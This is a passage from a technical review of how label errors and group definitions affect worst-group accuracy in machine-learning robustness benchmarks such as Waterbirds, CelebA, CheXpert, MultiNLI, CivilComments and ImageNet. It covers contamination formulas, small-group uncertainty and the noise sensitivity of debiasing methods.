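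An experiment by Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues shows how hard it is to separate hair from the rest of a portrait. Their training method splits each image into the region an ERM model relied on most and the rest. It treats one part as defining the class and combines it with the other part of an image from the opposite class. On the Waterbirds validation set, using the region the model relied on as the class-defining part gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.4%, and using the rest gave 22.6%. On CelebA, the two choices gave 84.6% and 83.9%. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues think the region the model relied on covered only part of the hair, so both parts still contained hair.

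Le and colleagues found signs that an ERM model picks up several of these cues. They trained one to recognise blond hair and examined its last hidden layer. Images of non-blond people with beards and images of non-blond young people occupied different regions there, although the training data had no labels for beards or age. They then tested robustness to five attributes besides gender, including the absence of a beard.

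Testing more attributes is a sensible response to the problem, but it also brings in more errors in the attribute labels. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images that CelebA labels as showing a beard and judged that 39.2% of them did not show one. Some of these people probably have stubble, which some annotators would count as a beard and others would not. Even so, a benchmark that groups people by this label would put many of them in a group that other annotators would not choose.

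### The skin-lesion benchmark needs a group that has no photographs

ISIC is an archive of photographs of skin lesions, and the task is to tell benign lesions from malignant ones. Le and colleagues used 20,394 of its images. There are coloured patches on the skin near 8,349 of the 17,881 benign lesions, but near none of the 2,513 malignant ones. A model could therefore learn that a patch means the lesion is harmless, which would be dangerous for a patient with both a patch and a melanoma.

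The archive subset contains no photographs of malignant lesions with coloured patches, so the group that would reveal a model's reliance on the patches is empty. Le and colleagues filled this group by using a program to paste patches onto photographs of malignant lesions, outside the lesion itself. On the resulting benchmark, ERM had a worst-group accuracy of 34.4%, GroupDRO 59.0% and DFR 77.7%. Their own method, PruSC, which removes part of a trained network and uses no group labels, reached 75.1%.

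GroupDRO and DFR need training examples from every group, so Le and colleagues also trained them on images with pasted patches. In that training data, every real patch appears with a benign lesion and every pasted patch with a malignant one. A pasted patch may have unusually sharp edges, or lack the shadows and skin texture around a real one. A model that learned to tell real patches from pasted ones could therefore classify every patched training image correctly without using the lesion. This would also raise its test score, because the malignant test images have pasted patches too.

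ERM and PruSC trained without the pasted images, so they could not learn to spot the pasting. DFR could, so its 2.6-point lead over PruSC may reflect either that shortcut or the benefit of having group labels. ERM may score low because it relies on patches, as the benchmark assumes, or because the odd-looking pasted patches confuse it.

A simple control would be to paste the same patches onto benign lesions that have none and see how the predictions change. A model that detects pasting would start to classify these lesions as malignant. One that treats any patch as a sign of a benign lesion would become more confident that they are benign. If a model ignores patches, its predictions would hardly change.

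Even with perfect pasting, a malignant photograph would lack other traits that may accompany real patches. Patches probably come from particular clinics or studies, whose photographs may also share a camera, lighting or patient age group. A model that uses these traits to recognise benign images would do well on the artificial group but could still miss a malignancy in a real patient from one of those clinics.

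These faults concern the patches, not the diagnoses. A melanoma recorded as benign would be an ordinary label error, because a biopsy can usually establish the correct diagnosis. Pathologists disagree about some borderline lesions, however.

### A program wrote the labels for CheXpert

CheXpert is a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. The benchmark that Yang and colleagues used for *Change is Hard* includes it, with the task of predicting whether an X-ray has "no finding" and with groups based on race and sex. Radiologists did not label the training images one by one for CheXpert. Its creators wrote a program that reads the reports that radiologists had already written for patients' care. It works in three steps:

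1. It searches the report for phrases from a list that covers each condition, such as the different ways of describing fluid around the lungs.
2. It applies hand-written rules to decide whether each mention is positive, negative or uncertain. "No evidence of pneumothorax" counts as negative, and "cannot exclude pneumonia" as uncertain.
3. It combines the mentions into one label per condition, and leaves the label blank if the report doesn't mention the condition.

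CheXpert tested the program on 1,000 reports that two radiologists had labelled by hand. It measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of the program's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Averaged over the conditions, F1 was about 0.95 for finding mentions, 0.90 for recognising negative ones and 0.77 for recognising uncertain ones.

This test measured how well the program reads reports, not how well its labels describe the X-rays. A radiologist may leave out an old fracture that the patient's doctor already knows about. The program then reads the report correctly but still mislabels the image, and a test that only compares its labels with the reports can't detect the error.

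An "uncertain" label is often correct, because the program should record uncertainty when the radiologist couldn't tell from the X-ray whether the patient had pneumonia. Researchers who need a yes-or-no label have to count these cases as positive, count them as negative or drop them, and each choice gives a different dataset.

The "no finding" label is especially vulnerable to reading errors. The program assigns it when it detects no disease that the report describes as present or uncertain, so missing a single mention of disease can make it label an abnormal X-ray as normal.

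### Four words decide the groups in MultiNLI

Four words define the negation groups in MultiNLI: "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". The list omits "not", the most ordinary negation in English, and it counts "There is no doubt that the man left" as negation, although the sentence affirms that he left. The group names are therefore misleading even when a program applies the list correctly. The score measures how a model handles these four words, and it is weak evidence of how the model handles negation in general.

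Unlike the background behind a bird, which does not affect the species, a negation word is also relevant to the correct label. Adding "never" to a sentence usually changes its meaning, and often the label too. A model should therefore use the word, but it should not predict "contradiction" just because the word is present, without comparing the two sentences.

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models make this mistake. They asked a language model to propose surface patterns in MultiNLI, each written as a short true-or-false code check, and kept ten that were associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. They then used another prompt to rewrite examples, removing a pattern while keeping the correct label, and measured how much a trained classifier's prediction changed.

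Negation in the second sentence passed this test for both classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa. Another pattern combined "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second. The odds of a contradiction were ten times higher in the data when this pattern was present, yet removing it had no clear effect on either classifier. The test had only 27 rewritten examples for that pattern, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Still, a strong correlation in a dataset doesn't prove that a model uses it.

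A human reviewer checked 50 of the rewritten MultiNLI pairs and found that 45 clearly kept their label. In the other five, the rewriting narrowed or softened the meaning, for instance by replacing "never" with "rarely". It is hard to remove a negation without changing something else about the sentence.

Ravuru and Srivastava treat the standard worst-group score on MultiNLI as secondary because they consider it confounded. Their debiasing methods train on groups built from the patterns they found, including negation, and the benchmark's groups are also built from negation words. A method can score well because its training targeted nearly the same words, so a high score doesn't show that the model has become better at comparing sentences in general.

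They prefer HANS, a test set of sentence pairs that share most of their words although the second sentence often doesn't follow from the first. The two tests rank their best methods for BERT differently:

| | Worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---:|---:|
| ERM | 62.1% | 52.4% |
| SCER | 73.9% | 59.6% |
| PoE-IPW-Group | 73.2% | 65.0% |

SCER uses MultiNLI's own negation indicator in training and has the highest worst-group score on that benchmark. PoE-IPW-Group does better than SCER on HANS. It trains the classifier alongside a small model that sees only the nine patterns that passed the rewriting test for BERT. These results are consistent with SCER's training being particularly well suited to the MultiNLI groups.

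The same objection partly applies to HANS. Three of the nine patterns measure how many words the two sentences share, which is the cue HANS tests, so PoE-IPW-Group was also trained against the cue it was later tested on. The results suggest that each method does best on the cue its training targeted. A fairer comparison would need a cue that neither method's training included.

The version of the test set also matters. Ravuru and Srivastava used MultiNLI's official development set, where the worst group, neutral pairs with negation, has 87 examples. The same group has 1,148 in the reshuffled test set that most of the robustness papers use. Each answer in the smaller set changes the group's accuracy by more than a percentage point, and three methods tied at 77.01% for RoBERTa because each got an average of 67 right.

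The labels in MultiNLI can also be disputed, since people differ over how much a sentence implies. Ravuru and Srivastava used ChaosNLI to choose the language model that checked their rewritten pairs. ChaosNLI has 100 human judgements for each pair, and the pairs were picked because people disagree about them, some almost evenly. On 1,350 examples, the chosen model agreed with the human majority 80.3% of the time. That figure can't serve as an error rate for MultiNLI, because the examples are unusually difficult, and where people split almost evenly, the majority answer isn't much more correct than the alternative.

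### A vote decides what counts as toxic in CivilComments

About ten crowdworkers judged a typical comment in CivilComments, and the dataset records the share who called it toxic. *WILDS* turns this share into a yes-or-no label, marking a comment toxic if at least half of its annotators did. A comment with five toxic votes out of ten therefore gets the same label as one with ten, but a different label from one with four.

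Chance decides the label in many close cases. If 40% of all crowdworkers would call a comment toxic, ten workers picked at random would still give it at least five toxic votes, and therefore the toxic label, 37% of the time. If 30% of all workers would call it toxic, it would get that label 15% of the time. These figures assume that workers vote independently, and they only show how unstable a close vote is. The recorded vote shares directly measure disagreement about each comment, but the yes-or-no label discards them.

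The vote shares also help distinguish the two kinds of problem. If all ten workers missed an insult because they didn't know the slang, the label is wrong, and someone who knows the slang could correct it. If they split five to five over a sarcastic remark, more votes might change the label without settling the question.

Crowdworkers also judged whether each comment mentions an identity, so group membership depends on a vote too. The groups overlap. A comment about black women counts as mentioning both black people and women, so a doubtful toxicity label on it affects the accuracy for both groups. About 61% of the test comments mention none of the eight identities and therefore belong to none of the sixteen groups. A model could get worse at judging these comments without changing its worst-group score.

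Ravuru and Srivastava found that the human identity judgements may matter less than expected. They used the patterns their method found in CivilComments to build groups for DFR. Six of the ten patterns contained identity words, but none covered "male" or "female". DFR with these groups reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.8% on the sixteen standard groups, compared with the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues got with human judgements.

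Word patterns may identify the groups well enough, or identity may contribute little to DFR's gain on this dataset. Equal-sized groups also make toxic comments as common as harmless ones in the retraining data. Liu and colleagues had already found that balancing the labels alone did about as well as a method that uses group labels.

The same paper shows that a classifier can score lower even when it does better at the benchmark's stated purpose, which is to reduce errors on harmless comments about identities. Using another debiasing method, Ravuru and Srivastava compared their patterns with the ten single words that best predicted the label, all of them insults. With their patterns, the classifier was more accurate on harmless comments about all eight identities, but it missed more of the toxic comments about all eight. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, against 69.3% with the list of insults.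 Someone who mainly wants to avoid flagging harmless comments might reasonably prefer the classifier with the lower score.

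## How can a few wrong labels move worst-group accuracy by many points?

A single wrong label changes measured accuracy more in a small group, and wrong labels also tend to concentrate in the smallest groups. In CelebA, the worst group is usually the 180 blond men in the test set, so both problems directly affect worst-group accuracy.

Take a task with two classes. Suppose a share $t$ of the examples in a recorded group really belong to the other class, such as dark-haired men whom someone recorded as blond. Call these examples intruders. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on the group's true members and $b$ its accuracy on the group that the intruders come from, here the non-blond men. The model's answer matches an intruder's wrong label only when the model makes a mistake, which happens with probability $1-b$. The measured accuracy is therefore

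$$m = (1-t)\,a + t\,(1-b) = a - t\,(a+b-1)$$

With two classes, a model that is right 90% of the time on both true groups loses 0.8 points of measured accuracy for each percentage point of contamination. A perfect model loses a full point and a model that guesses at random loses nothing, so wrong labels lower the scores of accurate models most. The loss can be larger in MultiNLI, which has three classes, because a wrong prediction on a mislabeled example counts as correct only if it matches the recorded class.

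### Why the smallest group suffers most

The share of intruders depends on the sizes of both groups:

$$t = \frac{eN}{n}$$

Here $N$ is the true size of the group that the mislabeled examples come from, $e$ is the share of that group recorded in the wrong class, and $n$ is the recorded size of the group they end up in. When the first group is much larger than the second, $N/n$ is high, so even a low error rate can make mislabeled examples a large share of the smaller group.

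Nobody has measured $e$ for blond hair in CelebA, although two annotators disagreed on one image in ten. For illustration, this example assumes that $e$ is 1% in every group. The test set has roughly 7,600 non-blond men, so about 76 of them would be mislabeled and counted among the 180 "blond men". The last column below gives the scores that a model with a true accuracy of 90% in every group would get.

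| Recorded group | Recorded size | Intruders | Share $t$ | Measured accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| blond men | 180 | 76 | 42% | 56% |
| blond women | 2,480 | 99 | 4% | 87% |
| non-blond women | 9,767 | 24 | 0.2% | 90% |
| non-blond men | 7,535 | 1 | 0.01% | 90% |

The model is equally accurate on all four true groups, but it appears to do about 30 points worse on blond men than on blond women. A reader would probably conclude that it relies on gender.

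The balanced test set of Waterbirds somewhat limits the effect of label errors on worst-group accuracy. If 1% of labels were wrong at random, about 3% of the images labeled as waterbirds on land would actually show landbirds. If the test set had the 95-to-5 skew of the training data, the figure would be about 40%.

### A worse model can get the higher score

Suppose model A is right on 90% of the true blond men and 90% of the non-blond men. Model B is right on 88% and 80%, so it is worse on both. With $t = 0.42$, their scores on the recorded blond men are:

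- Model A: $0.58 \times 0.90 + 0.42 \times 0.10 = 56.4\%$
- Model B: $0.58 \times 0.88 + 0.42 \times 0.20 = 59.4\%$

Model B scores higher because it more often classifies dark-haired men as blond, which matches the wrong labels. The two models' ranking reverses once $t$ exceeds one sixth, or 30 of the 180 images.

This matters for debiasing methods because many of them give up some accuracy on the large groups to gain accuracy on the small ones. If a method only made a model more likely to predict "blond" for any man, some of its new mistakes would match wrong labels and be counted as correct.

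Published scores suggest that 42% is too high for the real CelebA, at least if the errors fall on non-blond men at random. GroupDRO's worst-group accuracy is 88.9%, so it correctly classified at least that share of both the recorded blond men and the recorded non-blond men. Even if it classified every true blond man correctly, its accuracy on the recorded blond men could not exceed $1 - tb$. That limits $t$ to about $0.111/0.889 = 12.5\%$, or 22 images, which corresponds to an error rate of 0.3% among non-blond men.

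Even with 12% contamination, a model with 90% accuracy on both true groups would score about 80%. Model A would still beat model B, but by 0.6 points, or one image, instead of 2 points.

The limit doesn't hold if models repeat the annotators' mistakes. Most men wrongly labeled blond probably have hair that is nearly blond, and a model trained on similar labels may call it blond too. In that case, $b$ must be the accuracy on these men alone, which may be much lower than the accuracy on other non-blond men. The wrong labels then lower the model's score only slightly or even raise it, as with the towhees in Waterbirds.

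### Attribute errors can hide a model's reliance on the cue

If someone records a blond woman as a man, the class label is still right. She joins the blond men, and a model that calls her blond gets credit. With $c$ as the model's accuracy on the group that she really belongs to, the formula becomes

$$m = (1-t)\,a + t\,c$$

ERM is usually much more accurate on examples wrongly placed in the worst group than on those that belong there. Liu and colleagues measured ERM's accuracy at 89.1% on blond women and 47.2% on blond men. If the true accuracies were 89% and 47%, and 1% of blond women were recorded as men, about 25 of the 180 "blond men" would be women, and ERM's score on that group would rise from 47% to 53%. A debiased model with 89% accuracy on both groups would still score 89%, so its advantage would appear to be 36 points instead of 42. This kind of error therefore understates the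 benefit of debiasing.

Often the error rate is unknown. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) deals with a similar problem, in which group membership is known only as a probability. Its method is to calculate the corrected score for a range of plausible errors and report the lowest and highest results. The same can be done for label errors by solving the contamination formula for $a$:

$$a = \frac{m - t(1-b)}{1-t}$$

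Suppose a model scores 85% on the men labeled blond and classifies 90% of non-blond men correctly. If between 0 and 10% of the men labeled blond are actually non-blond, the model's true accuracy on blond men is between 85% and 93%.

### With 180 images, small differences mean little

Even with perfect labels, accuracy on 180 images is an imprecise estimate of accuracy on blond men in general. At 85%, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.85 \times 0.15 / 180} = 2.7$ points, so the 95% interval extends about 5 points either way. The Wilson interval, which suits small groups better, runs from 79% to 89%. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025) includes this interval in a toolbox for comparing subgroups.

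More images would narrow the interval around a group's score, but slowly. The variance of the score is typically inversely proportional to the number of examples, as *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) points out. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 4,900 images of blond men, and all of CelebA has 1,749. More images also wouldn't remove the effect of wrong labels, because the share of mislabeled images in the group would stay the same.

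The error bars in results tables usually show variation between training runs and leave out the uncertainty from a small test group. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) reports 88.4% worst-group accuracy for GroupDRO on CelebA, with a standard error of 0.6 points over five training runs. All five runs were tested on the same 180 worst-group images. With so few images, the interval is nearly 5 points either way, and more training runs would not narrow it.

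Separate confidence intervals can overstate the uncertainty in a comparison of two methods, because both are tested on the same images. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose two models disagree on 20 of the 180 images, with the first right on 12 and the second on 8. The first leads by 2.2 points, but 20 tosses of a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about half the time. Kirichenko and colleagues report 88.9% for GroupDRO and 88.3% for DFR on CelebA, a difference of one image.

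Taking the minimum over groups also biases the score downwards. If two groups have the same true accuracy, chance will make one of them look worse, and the benchmark reports the lower score. *Identification and Inference with Min-over-max Estimators* (2022) derives this bias from Jensen's inequality. For two groups of 180 images with a true accuracy of 85% each, the expected minimum is about 83.5%. For sixteen such groups, it would be about 80%.

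On CelebA, ERM is far less accurate on one group than on the others, so the bias hardly affects its score. The bias has more effect on a method that evens out accuracy across groups, so that method's score slightly understates its gain. The size of the bias varies by dataset. On Waterbirds, which has at least 642 test images per group, it should be less than a point for two groups with equal accuracy.

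Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in measures of the gap between groups, which exaggerate the gap, especially when some groups are small. Resampling the test data many times, the usual way to get a confidence interval, does not solve the problem because each resample adds more noise before the extremes are taken again. On an income dataset, differences between groups that had looked statistically significant were no longer significant after Lum and colleagues corrected for the exaggeration.

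One alternative is to find the worst group on one part of the test set and measure its accuracy on another. This removes the downward bias, but it may pick the wrong group and give a score that is too high. It also leaves fewer images for each step, a serious drawback when there are only 180.

### Methods that learn from mistakes also learn from wrong labels

Unlike the test-set errors discussed so far, wrong labels in the training set can damage the model itself, and some debiasing methods increase the damage.

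JTT, the method of Liu and colleagues, is one of these. With $E$ for the error set, the training examples that its first model gets wrong, and $\lambda$ for their extra weight, its second model minimises

$$J(\theta) = \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(\theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. The method assumes that the first model relies on the spurious attribute, so its mistakes should include many minority examples. But if a clear photograph of a landbird is labeled "waterbird", a model that correctly predicts "landbird" is counted as wrong. The photograph enters the error set, and the second model trains on its wrong label with extra weight.

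Even without added noise, the error set identifies the worst group only roughly. On Waterbirds, it had about 257 images, going by Liu and colleagues' figures. It included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of it. On CelebA, blond men made up only 9.4% of the error set.

Suppose someone flips 10% of the 4,795 training labels at random. If the first model disagrees with all of the roughly 480 wrong labels, those examples join the error set and outnumber its original members by nearly two to one. If each example in the set also counts 50 times, about 59% of the training weight falls on wrong labels, and the second model would fit the training data best by predicting the opposite of the true label.

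*Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* (Lee et al., 2022) tested JTT on Waterbirds with some of the training labels flipped. With 10% flipped, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 84.6% to 56.5%, below ERM's 64.8%. With 20% flipped, its average accuracy was 13.5%. The task has only two classes, so a model that is wrong this often has learned to tell the birds apart but usually predicts the opposite class.

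Making the first model more resistant to wrong labels doesn't help. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) explain in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that a model that doesn't fit a wrong label will predict a different one, which puts the example in the error set. SELF, a last-layer method of LaBonte and colleagues, is even more vulnerable to wrong labels because the version tested keeps only the misclassified examples with the highest loss. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.8% to 7.6% with 10% label noise.

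A similar effect seems to occur without any added noise. Ghaznavi and colleagues, who noticed wrong labels in CelebA, compared retraining on the misclassified Waterbirds images with the highest loss to retraining on misclassified images picked at random. When 95% of the training birds matched their background, the two methods worked about equally well, at 86.9% and 86.5%. When only 70% matched, picking by loss did worse, at 79.7% against 84.7%. With fewer mistakes due to the background, more of the high-loss images may have been mislabelled or simply difficult, but the experiment doesn't show which.

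### Results with added label noise

Three research groups flipped training labels at random and measured worst-group accuracy. The newest results are from *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, with 0, 10, 20 and 30% of the labels flipped.

| Source | Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
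|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | ERM | 68.7 / 64.8 / 64.9 / 62.9 | 48.7 / 47.7 / 48.0 / 48.5 |
| Oh and colleagues | JTT | 84.6 / 56.5 / 6.0 / 2.7 | 82.2 / 74.8 / 24.5 / 15.1 |
| Oh and colleagues | END | 82.8 / 84.2 / 83.2 / 81.8 | 82.6 / 79.7 / 81.1 / 77.8 |
| Stromberg and colleagues | SELF | 92.8 / 7.6 / 1.4 / 0.7 | 83.5 / 60.5 / 60.0 / 60.7 |
| Stromberg and colleagues | group downsampling | 92.3 / 89.5 / 86.9 / 78.1 | 85.7 / 84.6 / 84.1 / 83.1 |
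| Stromberg and colleagues | KNN-RAD | 90.9 / 90.7 / 89.9 / 86.9 | 83.9 / 83.2 / 82.3 / 79.5 |
| Jo and colleagues | GroupDRO | 90.6 / 72.9 / 54.3 / 52.2 | 89.3 / 66.9 / 59.5 / 54.8 |
| Jo and colleagues | AFR | 88.3 / 58.7 / 61.2 / 52.9 | 80.9 / 69.4 / 67.7 / 58.8 |
| Jo and colleagues | KNN-RAD | 91.0 / 82.4 / 74.7 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 80.0 / 78.1 / 70.2 |
| Jo and colleagues | POTER | 90.9 / 89.4 / 87.9 / 85.3 | 90.4 / 87.6 / 82.8 / 78.2 |

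ERM starts with low worst-group accuracy but loses little of it to wrong labels, because it gives every example the same weight. AFR, from Qiu and colleagues, retrains the last layer with more weight on examples that the first model predicts poorly, and its accuracy declines steeply. Group downsampling balances the groups much as DFR does and doesn't use the model's mistakes. Its accuracy holds up well, though in this experiment it also had correct attribute labels.

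GroupDRO concentrates on the group with the highest loss rather than on an error set, but wrong labels raise the loss. The contamination formula suggests why it does so badly. If groups are assigned using the flipped labels, 10% noise on Waterbirds moves about 350 landbirds into the training group "waterbird on land", where only 50 real waterbirds remain, so 87% of the group is mislabelled. GroupDRO then gives weight to a group that mostly teaches it to call landbirds waterbirds, while the "landbird on land" group has the same kind of image with the right label. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) found a related weakness with handwritten digits. When all the labels in one of three training groups were flipped at random, GroupDRO had a lower worst-group accuracy than a method that favours groups whose training also helps the others.

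The methods least affected by wrong labels find useful examples in other ways. END, proposed by Oh and colleagues, gives extra weight to examples on which the first model is uncertain. Uncertainty depends only on the model's output, so a wrong label on a clear photograph doesn't raise it directly. Oh and colleagues proved for a simplified linear task that wrong labels are no more common among highly uncertain examples than in the whole dataset, but are more common among high-loss ones. A neural network can still memorise wrong labels and become uncertain about them, so END trains its first model with a loss that discourages this.

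*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* allows extra weight only on sets of examples that a simple rule can pick out, such as waterbirds on land. Randomly mislabelled images have nothing simple in common, so they don't form such a set. The method outperformed JTT on noisy versions of both image datasets.

KNN-RAD, from Stromberg and colleagues, first replaces each label with the majority label among the example's nearest neighbours in the network's feature space, then upweights mistakes as before. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, it scores 86.9% in their own test but only 68.9% in a test by Jo and colleagues. The results probably differ because Stromberg and colleagues started from a network trained on correct labels and added noise only to the data for retraining the last layer. Wrong labels in a real dataset would usually affect both the initial training and the retraining.

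POTER, a method from Jo and colleagues, gives more weight to training images that resemble minority-group validation images with the same class label. A landbird mislabeled "waterbird" and pictured on land looks little like a real waterbird on land, so it gets a low weight.

Jo and colleagues also flipped labels only in the minority groups. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD fell from 88.1% to 7.5% on Waterbirds. Once most labels in a neighbourhood are wrong, a majority vote spreads the errors instead of correcting them. POTER still scored 78.3% with 60% of the minority-group labels flipped. General remedies for label noise may also protect small groups least. In an experiment on altered CIFAR-10 images, *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) found that noise-resistant training kept the model's confidence reliable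 for the majority when fewer than 25% of labels were wrong, but that even low error rates made it less reliable for the minority.

These experiments probably exaggerate the danger for the standard benchmarks. The known species errors affect about 72 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, or 1.5%, while the lowest nonzero noise level in the table is 10%. Real errors also follow patterns, such as the mislabeling of three species with "tern" in their names, and a model may learn those patterns instead of treating each wrong label as an exception. Nobody seems to have tested these methods with realistic errors at rates of 1 or 2%. Even the 0% results include some wrong labels, as Jo and colleagues acknowledge for Waterbirds.

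POTER's good results also depend on a validation set with correct class and group labels. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) reports only a slight loss of worst-group accuracy with up to 40% of the labels in its held-out training data corrupted, but it again uses a reliable set of group-labelled examples to guide the weighting. It recommends spending a limited annotation budget on that set. For CelebA, checking the smallest group would cost little, since the validation set has only 182 images labelled as blond men. If those labels aren't checked, the contamination formula applies to them as it does to the 180 in the test set.

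## What changed when ImageNet-based robustness benchmarks were relabelled?

People have relabelled ImageNet's entire validation set twice, so researchers can measure how much wrong labels change scores on it. The set has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes and usually serves as the test set. Many robustness benchmarks take their photographs or classes from ImageNet, including some that test for reliance on backgrounds. No one appears to have relabelled all of CelebA, MultiNLI or CivilComments, so researchers can only estimate the effect of wrong labels on scores for those datasets.

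### The 2021 audit of ten test sets

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) looked for wrong labels in ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. A program flagged examples whose labels were unlikely according to a trained model's predictions, and five crowdworkers then reviewed each flagged example, or a sample of them in the two largest sets. About half of the flagged labels were wrong, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more.

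ImageNet had 2,916 confirmed label errors, or about 6%. Experts who checked a sample of the unflagged images found many more, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. In more than half of the extra errors, a second label fitted the image just as well as the first, so the estimate is much lower if such images don't count as errors.

Northcutt and colleagues found that removing label errors barely changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the order almost reversed on the images whose labels people had corrected. On those images, the large NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if such images rose from 2.9% of the test set to about 9%. They suggest that larger models learn more of the labellers' systematic mistakes.

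The method used to find the errors may explain part of this reversal. The program that flagged them used a ResNet-50, and a label was "corrected" when most of the workers agreed with the label that network had predicted. Networks that resemble ResNet-50 have an advantage on such images, and ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th to second.

### How a failure screen collects wrong labels

Selecting for difficult images can also raise the share of mislabelled ones, even when the original labelling was careful. When models score too well on a test set, researchers often build a harder one by keeping images that models get wrong, which may include mislabelled images as well as hard ones. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured how many mislabelled images this screening collects by running 103 public classifiers on ImageNet's validation images and applying hundreds of different screens.

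Guo's main reference is ReImageNet, by Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*. Seven trained annotators drew a box around each prominent object in a photograph and named its class. Guo counts an original label as wrong if neither its class nor a duplicate of that class is among the boxed objects. The second reference is ReaL, from *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), for which raters accepted or rejected classes that models had proposed. The share of original labels that are wrong is 11.1% under ReImageNet and 15.7% under ReaL. The two give the same verdict on the original label for 86% of the images, but of the images whose label is wrong under at least one of them, fewer than a third have a label that is wrong under both.

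The effect of a screen follows from a simple identity. Let $N$ be the number of images, $\pi$ the share with a wrong label, $c$ the share of those mislabelled images that survive the screen, and $f$ the share of all images that survive. The share of wrong labels among the survivors is then

$$\theta = \frac{\pi c N}{f N} = \frac{\pi c}{f}$$

ReImageNet gives a clear verdict on 48,912 images and counts about 5,410 of them as mislabelled, so $\pi$ is 11.1%. The strictest screen keeps only images that all 66 supervised classifiers (models trained on ImageNet's labels) get wrong. It keeps 1,892 images, 1,833 of them with a clear verdict, so $f$ is about 3.7%. About 1,118 of the 5,410 mislabelled images pass this screen, so $c$ is about 20.7%. The mislabelled share of the kept images with a clear verdict is therefore $0.111 \times 0.207 / 0.0375$, or 61%.

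| Screen | All images that survive ($f$) | Mislabelled images that survive ($c$) | Wrong labels among survivors ($\theta$) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 100% | 100% | 11% |
| One ResNet-50 gets the image wrong | 24% | 59% | 28% |
| All 66 supervised classifiers get it wrong | 3.7% | 21% | 61% |

The strictest screen removes four out of five mislabelled images, because at least one classifier gives the same wrong answer as the label. But it removes an even larger share of correctly labelled images, leaving only about 1.6% of them.

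Only 204 of the surviving images, or 11%, are the kind a benchmark builder wants, showing a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models recognises. Another 26% are correctly labelled but show several labelled objects. Guo also ranked all the images by the classifiers' average confidence in the recorded label, a common way to find label errors. In an equal number of images from the bottom of this ranking, 58% had wrong labels, so the strict screen finds label errors about as well as this method does.

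One weakness is that models also helped with both relabellings. ReImageNet's annotators saw a list of classes suggested by an image-text model, and Volkov and colleagues warn that such suggestions may have influenced them. For images that every classifier gets wrong, the list probably omitted the original class more often, so annotators may have overlooked that class more often. That would make the 61% figure too high, but nobody seems to have measured by how much.

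The pattern also appears in other image sets. ImageNet-V2 contains 10,000 newer photographs, collected by the same recipe as ImageNet's validation set and relabelled by a separate group of people. Of the 726 images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, 67% are mislabelled. In the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, only 0.8% of labels disagree with the most common human answer. Yet the strictest screens made from Guo's most accurate CIFAR-10 models leave 13 to 36 images, and about half of them are mislabelled.

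### ImageNet-Hard has many wrong labels and ImageNet-A may not

ImageNet-Hard has 10,980 images that CLIP misclassified in all 324 zoomed and shifted crops. About half come from ImageNet's validation set, so Guo could look up their new labels. Of the 5,464 such images with a clear verdict, 32% show none of the answers the benchmark accepts. The benchmark's creators had already removed 2,280 images with debatable labels and estimated that 14.7% of the remaining labels were wrong.

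The other half is mostly sketches and ObjectNet photographs, which show everyday objects in unusual positions. One annotator checked a sample of these images without seeing any model's answers, reached a decision on 143, and judged 41% of those mislabelled. Some of the images judged mislabelled may have a correct label but show an object that nobody could recognise from the photograph.

ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 web photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified, came out much better. The same annotator found wrong labels on 10% of 140 decided images, with a 95% interval from 5% to 16%. That interval includes both ImageNet's overall rate of 11.1% and the 6.5% rate for the 200 ImageNet classes that ImageNet-A uses, so there is no measurable excess of wrong labels. However, the annotator couldn't decide on another 60 images, so the share could be anywhere from 7%, if all of their labels are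 right, to 37%, if all are wrong.

One likely reason is that ImageNet-A's screen let the model choose among only 200 classes. If a model would mistake a clearly photographed snake for a species outside the 200, the restriction forces it to choose another class. It may well choose the right one, in which case the screen drops the image. Guo tested this by applying a version of ImageNet-A's rule to the 10,000 validation images from those 200 classes. When the model could choose among all 1,000 classes, the rule kept 6.9% of the images, and 28% of those were mislabelled. With only 200 classes to choose from, it kept 2.3%, and 24% of those were mislabelled. The restriction removed correctly and wrongly labelled images at similar rates, so $c$ and $f$ fell together and $\theta$ hardly changed. A screen can therefore keep very few images without strongly favouring mislabelled ones.

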